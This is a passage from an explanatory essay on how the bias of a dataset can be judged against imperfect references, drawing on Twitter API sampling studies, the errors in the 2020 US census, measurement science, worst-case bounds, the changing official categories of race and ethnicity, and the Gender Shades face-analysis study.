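But if two datasets are meant to match the same target, the accuracy shows that at least one of them doesn't. The distance from C4 to the target plus the distance from the target to FineWeb can't be less than the distance from C4 to FineWeb. An accuracy of 87.4% means C4 and FineWeb are at least 0.75 apart, so one of them must be at least 0.37 from the target, whatever the target is. If layout doesn't matter, the accuracy of 72.4% still means one of them is at least 0.22 from the target.

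Torralba and Efros used a different test to find which datasets differed most from the rest. They trained each program to recognise cars using one dataset, then tested it on six. The average score was 53.4% on the program's own dataset and 27.5% on the others. The drop was 73% for Caltech-101 and only 7% for PASCAL VOC. This is a reason to distrust Caltech-101, but the test uses the other datasets as the reference. If most of them shared a fault, a dataset without it could look unusual, as with the pool of search engines.

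Dataset classification also makes datasets with shared faults look better than they are. Liu and He tested all 20 three-dataset combinations from a set of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The four exceptions were exactly the combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. Their similarity isn't evidence that either represents the world well. Similarly, any writing that Common Crawl misses is absent from all seven of Mansour and Heckel's corpora, so comparing the corpora with one another can't reveal the gap.

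*No Classification without Representation* (2017) reports where the pictures in two large datasets, ImageNet and Open Images, came from. Among pictures whose location could be traced, China supplied 1% and India about 2% in both datasets, although the two countries have more than a third of the world's people. Because both datasets share this shortage, a model could hardly use it to tell them apart. *REVISE* (2020) found a similar problem in YFCC, which heavily over-represents the United States and covers Africa very sparsely. Population figures make such faults obvious, so it is worth comparing a dataset with a census on any variable both record, even if no reference exists for the images as a whole.

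Researchers also have to decide which differences between datasets matter. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted four collections of chest X-rays to the same file format and size and cropped the images to the lungs. A network still identified the source with a score of 99.3%, and it scored 88.6% from outlines of the organs alone. Traces of the scanner may be only a nuisance to a researcher who wants varied anatomy, but they can be dangerous in a diagnostic program. If one collection contains more cases of a disease, the program may learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease.

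One practical way to compare datasets is to test whether their differences affect a model's performance. Mansour and Heckel trained the same small language model on each of their seven corpora and found that the differences affected how well it predicted text. Each version was the best at predicting new text from the corpus it was trained on. A version trained on an equal mixture came second on every corpus and did best on two outside tests.

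### Does the method need one visual world?

Torralba and Efros wrote that it makes little sense to speak of a bias-free picture of the visual world without specifying the observer and the task, since a wandering bird sees a different world from a wandering human. They chose as their target the surroundings that people typically encounter and the task of detecting common objects. This target depends on a purpose, so it doesn't require an absolute truth.

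Lopez-Paz and Oquab test only whether two samples come from the same distribution, so the test works even if there is no population that both should represent. Calling the difference bias does require a common target. If YFCC were a fair sample of Flickr and CC a fair sample of captioned images on the web, a network would still tell them apart, though neither would be biased relative to its own target. Having different targets is a weaker defence against the charge of bias when people offer both datasets for the same use, such as training general-purpose vision systems.

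Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, tried to learn the visual world from the datasets themselves. Their model has a separate "bias vector" for each dataset and one set of weights (numbers that determine its decisions) common to all of them, which they call "visual world weights". That name is too ambitious, because the common weights can only reflect what the datasets share, including their shared faults. If every dataset consisted mainly of American and European photographs, the common weights would mainly reflect America and Europe.

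## Checking the reference sample itself

Comparing a working sample with its reference won't reveal a fault that both have. This is because the gap (W − R) equals the working sample's error (W − T) minus the reference's error (R − T), where T is the share the data should show.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the working sample and 20% of the reference, and its true share is 23%. The working sample's error is −13 points and the reference's error is −3, so the measured gap between the two samples is −13 − (−3) = −10 points. An analyst who relies on this gap correctly concludes that the group is underrepresented but understates the shortfall. A developer who raises the group's share to 20% to match the reference will still leave it three points below its true share.

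Now suppose the people who compiled the reference recruited in the same places as the developer and missed the same people, so the group's share is 10% in both samples. Both are 13 percentage points below the correct share, so the gap between them is −13 − (−13) = 0, and an auditor who relies on that gap will approve a sample with less than half the correct share.

The same formula can be rearranged as W − T = (W − R) + (R − T), so an analyst can use an imperfect reference to estimate the range of the distortion if they know roughly how large the reference's error could be. If the gap is −10 points and the reference is off by at most three points in either direction, the distortion is between −13 and −7. Researchers who used Twitter data spent a decade looking for evidence about the size of the reference's error.

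### Twitter's feeds

Twitter (renamed X in 2023) let researchers collect tweets through several APIs (channels through which one program requests data from another). The free Streaming API returned tweets that matched a query, such as a keyword, up to 1% of all tweets on the platform at that moment. If more tweets matched, Twitter returned only some of them and did not publish how it chose them. The Firehose delivered every public tweet but was very expensive.

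For *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013), Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues sent identical queries about Syria to the Firehose and the free Streaming API for four weeks from 14 December 2011. They received 1,280,344 tweets from the Firehose and 528,592 from the Streaming API. On an average day the Streaming API supplied 43.5% of the matching tweets, but its coverage fell when interest in Syria surged, which is when a researcher would most want the data.

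How much this mattered depended on the measure. Both feeds ranked long lists of popular hashtags similarly, but the free feed was unreliable for short lists such as the top ten, where its ranking was sometimes negatively correlated with the Firehose's. Random samples of the same size from the Firehose got the top ten almost right, so the small number of tweets did not cause the errors. The free feed identified an average of 53 of the 100 most widely retweeted users on a single day, and it identified 73 over the whole four weeks.

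It also returned 90% of the tweets that had a location, because the query included a map area around Syria. Outside that area, coverage was 39%, and North America's share of the located tweets was 27.5% instead of 22.3%. Morstatter and colleagues considered the two geographical distributions similar. But if Twitter had picked these tweets independently at random, a five-point difference would be at least four times the typical chance error.

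Few researchers could afford the Firehose, so Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014), in *When is it Biased?*, tested a free substitute, the Sample API. It took no query and delivered 1% of all tweets, supposedly at random. They collected its tweets for four hours on 30 August 2013, kept those containing "syria", and compared the most common hashtags with those in 214,383 matching tweets from the Firehose.

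Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was used to compare hashtag rankings from the Sample API and the Firehose. It was 0.99 for the top ten hashtags and 0.55 for the top 40. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the rankings were independent, but this is a very weak requirement, because even a badly skewed sample can produce a ranking related to the true one. Stronger evidence is that the Sample API's results resembled those of 100 random samples drawn from the Firehose. But the check covered one keyword on one afternoon, and 1% of the matching tweets is only about 2,100.

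After this check they treated the Sample API as unbiased and used it to judge the Streaming API:

1. Count a hashtag's tweets in each time period in both feeds, and rescale each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the shape of the trend matters.
2. Draw 100 new samples at random from the Sample API's own tweets, allowing the same tweet to appear more than once, and calculate the trend in each. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
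3. Find the mean and standard deviation of the 100 values for each period.
4. Flag the Streaming API as biased in any period where its value is more than three standard deviations from that mean.

For the hashtag #believemovie on 5 August 2013, the method flagged one morning spike that the Streaming API under-represented and two later spikes that the API exaggerated. The method doesn't work for rare hashtags, because if the Sample API contains no tweets with a hashtag in some period, none of the 100 new samples do either.

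Bootstrapping estimates how much the Sample API's figures would vary by chance. It cannot detect a systematic error in the Sample API, because it draws every new sample from the same tweets. The band of three standard deviations therefore reflects only random error, not any doubt about the Sample API that remained after the four-hour check.

*Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) showed that Twitter's 1% feed consisted of the tweets that reached its servers between milliseconds 657 and 666 of each second, rather than a random sample. A person can't control the millisecond at which a tweet arrives, but a program can aim for that window. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, the researchers sent 2,000 timed tweets with the hashtag #trump, and 1,222 of them entered the feed. Random selection would have admitted about 20. The extra tweets quadrupled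 the hashtag's activity in the feed, and anyone who treated them as a 1% sample would have inferred that about 120,000 tweets had been sent.

The feed could also become biased by accident. A program that tweets at fixed intervals, such as an automatic weather station, tends to tweet in the same part of the second every time. One of the researchers' own test accounts sent 4,512 tweets exactly 42 seconds apart, and none of them entered the feed, although a random sample would have included about 45. Other automated accounts happened to tweet during the sampling window and were heavily over-represented. Totals over many such accounts may still be about right, because the over-represented accounts offset the missing ones, but a researcher who wants to know which accounts are most active will get a wrong answer.

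*Variation across Scales* (2020) reports that for simple counts, such as tweets per user or per hashtag, it is reasonable to assume that every tweet had the same chance of being in Twitter's sample. It also reports that the notices Twitter sent when it withheld tweets gave a close estimate of how many were missing. Researchers could therefore estimate their coverage without buying the Firehose.

### An archive with half its tweets missing

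In 2021 Twitter gave academics free access to a search of its whole archive. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, first tested it on tweets they had sent themselves, so they knew what it should return. They sent 3,400 tweets containing a random string of 42 characters, then searched for the string and retrieved all of them.

Next they repeated searches on 20 online controversies from 2011 to 2014. An old 10% feed had supplied 165,267 tweets on these topics, which implied a total of about 1.65 million, but the archive returned only 799,033, or 48%. To find out why, they looked up the 90,908 tweets from the old feed that the new search had not returned. Users or Twitter had removed 73% of them, users had made another 27% private, and only 421 were still public. The archive search therefore returned almost all the tweets that were still public,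 but about half of the original tweets no longer were.

A paid archive service for companies did slightly worse than the free service, though it might seem the more authoritative reference. For the same searches, it returned 774,485 tweets and missed 24,978 that the free service had found.

Tweets can also disappear quickly, and in another of their tests, 6.1% were gone within 24 hours. Two researchers who search the archive years after an event will both miss the deleted tweets, so comparing their datasets won't reveal that those tweets are missing. This is particularly serious for research on online abuse, because Twitter removes abusive tweets. Pfeffer and colleagues warn that someone who studies abuse this way may end up measuring how well the platform removes it.

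### What researchers can obtain now

Twitter ended free access to its API in February 2023, according to *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (2024). A month earlier, *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) had presented a complete 24 hours of tweets, a reference that would now be much harder to assemble. X now offers the Firehose and the 1% and 10% samples only under individually negotiated contracts, according to its *Enterprise API pricing and custom plans*. Everyone else can read up to two million posts a month, at half a cent each. Buying as many posts as the 2013 study took from the Firehose would cost about $6,400 at that price, but the buyer would have no complete feed to check them against.

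Researchers who qualify under the EU's Digital Services Act should soon have free access to X's public data. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X would provide the free access under an action plan. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient. Elon Musk, who controls X, is trying to have the fine overturned, with support from the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

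Free access does not guarantee a good reference. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of the research services that Meta and TikTok already provide. The researchers ran test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended, and then requested the same posts through the official services. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high.

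Bekavac and Palmieri call their own collection a ground truth. The term fits when testing whether a service can return a post that somebody definitely saw. The collection would be a weaker reference for what voters in general saw, because it comes from a few test accounts, which are themselves a sample of users.

### Undercounts in the 2020 US census

Official statistics have errors too, but their publishers often measure those errors. After the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau interviewed a separate sample of households for its Post-Enumeration Survey and matched the people it found to the census records. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

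Suppose census takers record 900 people in a district and the later survey finds 800, of whom 720 are also in the census. The census therefore contains 90% of the people in the survey. If it contains 90% of everyone else as well, the district has 900/0.9 = 1,000 residents, and the census missed 100 of them.

The Bureau used this method to estimate that the census undercounted Hispanic residents by 4.99%, Black residents by 3.30% and American Indians living on reservations by 5.64%. The estimated overcounts were 2.62% for Asian residents and 1.64% for non-Hispanic White residents. For the whole country, the net error was an undercount of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The census omitted about 18.8 million people, but these omissions were nearly offset by duplicates, other mistaken entries and people whom the Bureau had added by statistical estimation.

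These errors have a modest effect on most comparisons with the census. Under the census's own ethnic categories, Hispanic residents made up 18.7% of the 2020 count. Correcting for the undercount raises this to about 19.7%, if the estimated rates also hold for people the survey didn't cover, such as nursing home residents. A dataset with 10% Hispanic subjects would be 8.7 points below the published figure and 9.7 points below the corrected one, so the correction would hardly change anyone's opinion of it. But a dataset that matched the published figure would still be about one point below the corrected one.

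The follow-up survey can miss the same people as the census. If another 100 people in the district above avoid all officials, neither the census takers nor the interviewers will find them. The three counts stay at 900, 800 and 720, so the estimate stays at 1,000, although the true population is 1,100. The error shared by the census and the survey cancels out, as it did for the two samples that missed the same people.

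For that reason the Bureau also makes an estimate that does not depend on people responding to a survey. It uses records of births, deaths and migration and, for older people, enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme. For children under five, this method gave an undercount of about 5.4%, compared with 2.8% in the survey. Both methods indicate that the census missed young children, but the estimate from records is nearly twice as high.

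### Does the chain of references end?

Each of these checks relied on another reference. Researchers judged the Streaming API by the Sample API and the Sample API by the Firehose, and the Bureau judged the census by a survey and then by birth records. A sceptic can always ask how anyone knows that the last reference is right. Philosophers call such a series a regress, and call it vicious if no step has any support until all of them are complete. If this regress were vicious, nobody could justify calling a dataset distorted.

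An analyst can use a reference without proving it correct, but must show that its error is small compared with the gap. In the example with Hispanic subjects, census error could explain the 8.7-point gap only if the census had overstated the Hispanic share by nearly nine points. The follow-up survey suggests that the census understated the share by one point. Further checks might change that estimate to two points or zero, but the dataset would still have far too few Hispanic subjects.

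An additional reference is useful only if it can be wrong in a different way from the earlier ones. Birth records are a good check on a door-to-door count because a family that ignores an interviewer has usually still registered its baby. Morstatter and colleagues also sent identical Streaming API queries from the United States and Austria, but Twitter selected the tweets for both. In a typical pair, 97.6% of the tweets returned by either query appeared in both. This agreement shows that a researcher's location made little difference, but not that Twitter's selection was fair.

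Sometimes the last reference in a chain is something the researchers made themselves. Pfeffer and colleagues searched for their own 3,400 tweets, so they knew how many there should be without needing another reference. But such a test covers only material like the test items. A search that retrieves every tweet containing a meaningless string may still miss tweets on a popular topic. When the team collected live tweets about Ukraine for five minutes, three methods of access gave noticeably different results.

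The regress of checking each reference against another is a serious obstacle when one organisation controls every reference. The Firehose was the final standard for Twitter's other feeds, but outsiders could test its completeness only in small ways. Web corpora pose a similar problem if they all come from Common Crawl. Adding more references of the same kind does not make the conclusion more reliable.

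### Reference values in measurement science

Metrologists, who study measurement, have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Their standard dictionary, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, defines measurement bias as an estimate of a systematic error. To make that estimate, a laboratory measures an object that has a reference value with a stated uncertainty.

For example, a laboratory tests a balance with a weight certified as 100.000 grams, with a standard uncertainty of 0.002 grams. The average of many readings is 100.015 grams, with a standard uncertainty of 0.003 grams, so the estimated bias is 0.015 grams. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine to √(0.002² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.0036 grams. The estimated bias is about four times that, so the laboratory can be fairly confident that the balance is biased.

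The weight's certificate has authority because somebody compared the weight with a better one, which had itself been compared with a better one still. Metrologists require each comparison to add its uncertainty to the total. Nobody did this for the Twitter feeds. Vetting the Sample API for four hours left some uncertainty, which should have widened the band that researchers later used to judge the Streaming API, but they had no figure for it.

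A definition can end a chain of references, but it doesn't prevent the chosen standard from drifting. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, its official copies became roughly 50 micrograms heavier relative to it. Because the cylinder weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, the copies had officially gained mass, though the cylinder might physically have lost some. Metrologists could measure the gap very precisely but couldn't tell which object had changed. They have since defined the kilogram through a constant of physics.

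Metrologists disagree about whether they need the idea of a true value. On the traditional view, a quantity has one true value, which nobody can know exactly, and error is the distance from it. Those who want to drop the idea point out that nobody can enter the true value in a calculation. They would only check whether results are compatible, meaning that the results differ by no more than their combined uncertainty allows. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the field's main manual, takes a milder position. It avoids the phrase "true value" because it treats the value of a quantity and its true value as the same thing, which makes the word "true" redundant.

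Compatibility is a good working test for data. Suppose the group with a 10% share is in a random sample of 1,000 people, and the 20% reference comes from a random sample of 400. The standard errors are about 0.9 and 2 percentage points, which combine to about 2.2. The ten-point gap is too large for the samples to be compatible, so something other than chance must explain it. But compatibility can't replace truth, because two samples that miss the same people can be compatible and both be wrong. Calling them wrong assumes that the group has a true share, which neither sample matches.

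The *Vocabulary* also describes a view between these positions, and it fits social data well. No definition of a quantity is detailed enough to pick out exactly one value. A table, for example, has no single length to the nearest millionth of a millimetre, because its edges are rough and it expands in warm air. A range of lengths satisfies the definition, and metrologists call the width of that range definitional uncertainty.

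The number of US residents aged 65 or older also depends on how officials count people such as a retired couple who spend half the year abroad, and different reasonable rules give slightly different totals. Miceli and colleagues are right that no single figure exists independently of such decisions. But when all the reasonable rules give shares within a fraction of a percentage point of one another, a dataset 17 points below them is distorted under every rule. The objection is much stronger when reasonable definitions give very different answers.

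### When no reference is trustworthy

An analyst who trusts no reference can still calculate how wrong the data could be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as worst-case bounds, from around 1990. For example, suppose the data record 80% of a population's answers to a yes-or-no question, and 60% of the recorded answers are "yes". Recorded yeses then make up 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the population. The true figure must be between 48%, if everyone in the missing 20% would say no, and 68%, if they would all say yes.

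In general, if the data cover a fraction f of the population and a fraction y of the recorded answers are "yes", the bounds are

f × y and f × y + (1 − f).

The distance between the lowest and highest possible rates is 1 − f, the fraction of the population that is missing, however many people the data contain. The method is therefore useful for administrative records that cover most of a population, but nearly useless for ordinary surveys. The Facebook vaccination survey reached about 250,000 of 250 million American adults in a week, and 70% of its respondents said they were vaccinated. Without further assumptions, that result is consistent with any adult vaccination rate from 0.07% to 99.97%.

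An analyst can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. If the analyst can safely assume that between 40% and 80% of the missing people would answer "yes", the range shrinks from 48–68% to 56–64%. Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Starting with the widest bounds lets readers see how much of the final answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

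Sometimes a mild assumption is enough. To conclude that most of the population would say yes, the analyst in this example only has to believe that more than a tenth of the missing people would. Or suppose that 48% of the original tweets about some controversy survive and 10% of those are abusive. The worst-case bounds on the abusive share of the originals are 5% and 57%. If deleted tweets were at least as likely to be abusive as surviving ones, which is plausible, at least 10% of the originals were abusive.

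The bounds can also show that a reference is wrong. If the records are accurate, the share of yeses is between 48% and 68%, so another source that puts it at 75% for the same population and question must be wrong. A source that puts it at 55% is within the bounds but may still be wrong.

Worst-case bounds depend on some outside knowledge. The analyst has to know roughly what share of the population the data cover, which is 80% here. The recorded answers must also be correct. If up to 5% of them could be wrong in either direction, the range widens to 44–72%.

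The method also assumes that the population has a definite value between the bounds. Every missing person must have a yes-or-no answer, even if nobody ever learns it. That is reasonable for a question such as whether someone has received a vaccine, but less so when the answer depends on how a census draws its categories, or when competent people disagree about the right label.

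## When the variable is a social category

Everyone has a date of birth, so even people missing from the data have a definite age. Critics argue that race, ethnicity and gender have no distribution to discover until somebody has chosen a way of classifying people. The same population can produce different census shares depending on the wording of the question, the options on the form, who answers, how officials code the answers, and the date. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the racial and ethnic categories for all federal data, accepts part of this argument. In its latest revision, OMB (2024) calls the categories "sociopolitical constructs".

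On a modest version of the argument, a racial group's share has meaning only relative to a classification scheme. A radical version adds the claim that no scheme gives correct or incorrect answers, so no dataset can really under-represent a racial group. Census evidence supports the modest version and gives some reasons to doubt the radical one.

### Wording and options

The 2020 US census asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, and the race question had no Hispanic option. According to OMB, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic, over 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone.

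The Census Bureau had already tested a single question that offers "Hispanic" alongside the racial categories. Bentley and Jones, who led this research, report that in a 2010 experiment the share of "Some Other Race" was as high as 7% with separate questions and under 0.5% with the combined one. The combined question also lowered the White share to about the level that separate questions give for non-Hispanic White people. In a larger 2015 test, which sampled about 1.2 million households, roughly 70% of Hispanic respondents to the combined question ticked only "Hispanic". The same person may therefore count as White on one form and not on the other, even if their view of their own identity hasn't changed.

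In a further test in 2016, the Census Bureau (2018) found no significant differences between the formats in the shares for the Hispanic, Black, Asian and Pacific Islander categories.

The 2015 test also included a "Middle Eastern or North African" option. Federal statistics have long counted people who give such origins as White. Some members of the public wanted the new category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but most people in these groups didn't choose it. The share of Armenian respondents who chose White fell from 90.8% without the option to 79.0% with it, and 12.6% chose the new category. Among Somali respondents, 94.2% chose Black and none chose the new category. These results suggest that people's answers are not determined by the form alone.

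Official figures on race depend on how answers are coded as well as how questions are worded. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the share of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change. An image collection with 6% multiracial subjects would have had about twice the official share in 2010 and a little more than half of it in 2020.

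The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people aged 16 and over whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth, and about 262,000 people, or 0.5%, said no. People who spoke little English were much more likely to say no, and the sociologist Michael Biggs argued that many of them had misunderstood the question. Scotland's 2022 census instead asked people directly whether they were trans or had a trans history. In 2024 the Office for National Statistics gave up the status of the England and Wales figures as accredited official statistics. If Biggs is right, a count of a social category can be mistaken, because a person who misreads a question gives a false answer.

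### Changed answers

*America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) linked the responses of about 162 million people to the 2000 and 2010 US censuses. Some 9.8 million of them, or 6%, had a different race or Hispanic response in 2010. Responses were fairly consistent for non-Hispanic people recorded as only White, only Black or only Asian. Changes were much more common among American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people recorded with several races, and in Hispanic people's race responses.

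The 6% of people whose responses changed between 2000 and 2010 did not necessarily change their identity. When the Bureau re-interviewed a sample of households shortly after the 2010 census, 6% of people had a different race response. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the linked records were not a representative sample, but they suggest that much of the change over the decade was of a kind that also occurs within months. Liebler and colleagues could not tell who in a household had filled out the form, so a father may have answered for his daughter in 2000 and the daughter for herself in 2010. By 2010, the Bureau had also added the word "origin" to the Hispanic question.

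Inconsistent answers can all be true. Bentley and Jones describe someone who reports being White and Native Hawaiian on one occasion, only Native Hawaiian on another and only White on a third. Each answer accurately describes part of the person's background. An auditor who treats one answer as correct and the others as errors is applying a rule that the person never agreed to.

People moving between groups often has little effect on a comparison of shares, because, as Liebler and colleagues found, the number who join a group is often close to the number who leave. Suppose a group has a million members in one census, and 300,000 people leave it while 310,000 join. By the next census the group will have grown by 1%, and a dataset's gap from the reference will hardly change, although almost a third of the group's members are different people. The turnover matters more when the analyst studies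 the members themselves. If well-educated people move from one group to another, average education in both groups can change even if nobody gains or loses a qualification.

Such changes also occur outside the United States. In the UK, 23% of people in the "Caribbean" group and the same share of the "African" group changed category between the 1991 and 2001 censuses, according to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, but the White group was stable. A study cited in *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* found that about 10% of the people counted as Indigenous in Australia in 2006 had moved to a non-Indigenous category by 2011 or left the question blank.

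### Self-report and observation

*Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* recounts that in the first US census, in 1790, census-takers decided each person's category by looking at them. Census respondents now classify themselves. *Diversity-in-a-dish*, a paper on cell models for medical research, notes that biomedicine still uses both methods, and that a clinician or clerk may assign a label based on a patient's appearance, name or accent.

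Race as recorded on death certificates can be compared with how people classified themselves. A funeral director records the dead person's race, usually after asking the family and sometimes from appearance. In *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates in the United States*, Arias, Heron and Hakes (2016) matched certificates with the same people's answers to earlier surveys. The certificates were highly accurate for White and Black people, but they misclassified 3% of Hispanic people and 40% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. An analyst who divides deaths counted from certificates by a population count based on self-reported race will therefore get a death rate for American Indians that is much too low.

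Makers of face datasets often ask annotators to guess the race of strangers, and an auditor then compares the guesses with census self-reports. Some of the gap between the two will come from the difference in method, and for American Indians it could be most of the gap.

Observers also disagree with one another. In a long-running US survey, interviewers recorded at the end of most interviews whether the respondent was Black, White or of another race. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) found that this record changed at least once between 1979 and 1998 for 20% of respondents. Changes were more likely after events such as imprisonment or unemployment, so Saperstein and Penner argued that a person's social position affects the race that others see.

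Kramer, DeFina and Hannon (2016), in *Racial Rigidity in the United States*, replied that measurement error could explain the pattern. Even a 1% chance of ticking the wrong box on each of 17 occasions would give about 16% of respondents at least one wrong entry. Both sides assume that a recording error differs from a real change in how an interviewer sees someone, and therefore that there are facts about observed race, even though observers create the category.

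### One dataset that is over- and under-representative

Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, gives two estimates for 2024. The estimate based on ancestry alone is 3,095,000 people, or 0.91% of a population of about 340 million. The estimate that also uses birthplace, language, race and family relationships is 5,197,000, or 1.53%.

Suppose a company has voice recordings from 100,000 US residents and has asked each of them the relevant questions. It recruited many of them through Lebanese and Egyptian community associations, whose members readily report their ancestry. In the data, 1,000 people belong to the group by ancestry, and another 200 belong only by the other criteria.

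| Definition | In the dataset | Expected from the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry only | 1,000 | 910 | 10% too many |
| Ancestry and other factors | 1,200 | 1,529 | 22% too few |

Chance would typically move these counts by 30 to 40 people, so it explains neither result. The company also applied each definition consistently to the dataset and the population. The two results have opposite signs because people who qualify only under the wider definition make up 40% of the wider group in the population but 17% in the dataset.

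The results are consistent, because the dataset contains plenty of people who report Middle Eastern or North African ancestry and too few of those whose only connection to the region is their birthplace, language or family. If the company wants software that understands Arabic and Persian accents, the missing people may be the ones it needs most. But the company cannot say whether the group is under-represented until it has chosen a definition of the group.

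If an analyst mixes the two definitions and compares the dataset's 1,200 people with the 910 expected from ancestry alone, they will find a 32% surplus that exists under neither definition.

### The US standards in late 2026

The 2024 revision of the federal standards requires a combined question on race and ethnicity and makes "Middle Eastern or North African" a category separate from White. Agencies have been slow to adopt these changes. OMB (2025) moved the final deadline for existing data collections from March 2029 to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans.

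The 2030 census may not ask about race. Officials argue that the count should be "colorblind" and that questions about race could distort it, in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September. Contreras reports that the Bureau also expects more people to respond to a shorter form. The Bureau could still ask about race in its American Community Survey and take information from government records. Civil rights advocates object that this would give the government more power to decide people's race for them. According to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026), the public had submitted 149,928 comments when the consultation closed on 2 November, and the Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 2027.

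The outcome will affect anyone who uses the census as a reference. A survey would be less precise for small groups and small areas, and administrative records may hold a label that an official assigned. If the proposal goes through, a group's recorded share could rise or fall between 2020 and 2030 entirely because the source changed.

### The 2018 study of face analysis

Skin colour is visible and doesn't depend on a national list of races, so it might avoid these difficulties. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used it in *Gender Shades*, probably the best-known study of bias in face data. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They rejected racial categories because these differ between countries and people within one category can look very different.

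Buolamwini and Gebru instead used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists had developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It has six types, and they called the first three "lighter" and the last three "darker". They labelled two existing face datasets this way and found that 79.6% of the subjects in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. Ho and Beyan later repeated these figures without saying what the shares should be. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the subjects in IJB-A.

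Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own dataset from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women made up 44.6% of it, and people with darker skin 46.4%. It is a coverage sample, built to measure how well the software works for each of four groups rather than to represent the world's population.

The error rates differed enormously:

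| Software | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Miceli and colleagues summarise the study by saying that the software was up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. Such ratios are unstable when one of the error rates is close to zero. IBM's ratio is above 100, and Microsoft's is undefined. The differences in error rate, which range from 21 to 34 percentage points, are a better measure.

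The study showed that three commercial products worked far worse for one group than for another, and that two well-known datasets contained few members of that group. It could not show that the shortage caused the errors, because the companies had not disclosed their training data. The finding about errors comes from comparing the software's classifications with the parliamentarians' recorded gender, so it depends on the gender labels and the skin-type groups but not on any assumption about how common darker skin ought to be.

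The gender and skin-type categories both leave things out. Buolamwini and Gebru inferred gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. They used two labels because the software did, and acknowledged that this reduces a complex concept. The results therefore don't measure how the software treats non-binary people. The Fitzpatrick scale has more categories for lighter skin than for darker skin, and it describes a reaction to sunlight that a photograph doesn't show. A dermatologist made the final decision on each skin type, but had to infer it from a picture taken under unknown lighting.

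Researchers have since changed most of these choices. In 2022 Google released a scale of ten skin tones by the sociologist Ellis Monk, which covers darker skin in more detail. For the second version of its *Casual Conversations* dataset, released in 2023, Meta paid 5,567 people in seven countries to record videos and state their own age and gender, and annotators judged their skin tone on both scales. Sony's FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 images published in 2025, also relies on self-reported information, including pronouns and ancestry. Google's image service stopped labelling people as men or women in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender classification.

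Labels on a finer scale still depend on who assigns them. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann et al., 2023) reports that annotators in different parts of the world applied Monk's ten tones in systematically different ways. If a company moves its annotation to another continent, the measured skin-tone distribution of its dataset may change even though the images stay the same.

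### Construct validity

Social scientists examine such choices by assessing *construct validity*, the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue that many disputes about fair algorithms are really about a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured.

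A measurement of race can be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when repeated, without being valid, meaning it captures what it is meant to measure. Liebler and colleagues cite a survey from late 2000 that tried to reach the same people who had filled out census forms earlier that year. Of those recorded as White, Black or Asian, 97% to 98% gave the same answer again, but only about 40% of those who had reported several races reported several again. By this test, "White" is a very reliable category. But an Iranian American who finds no better option may tick "White" every time, so her answer can be perfectly reliable and still be a poor measure of how she sees herself or how others treat her.

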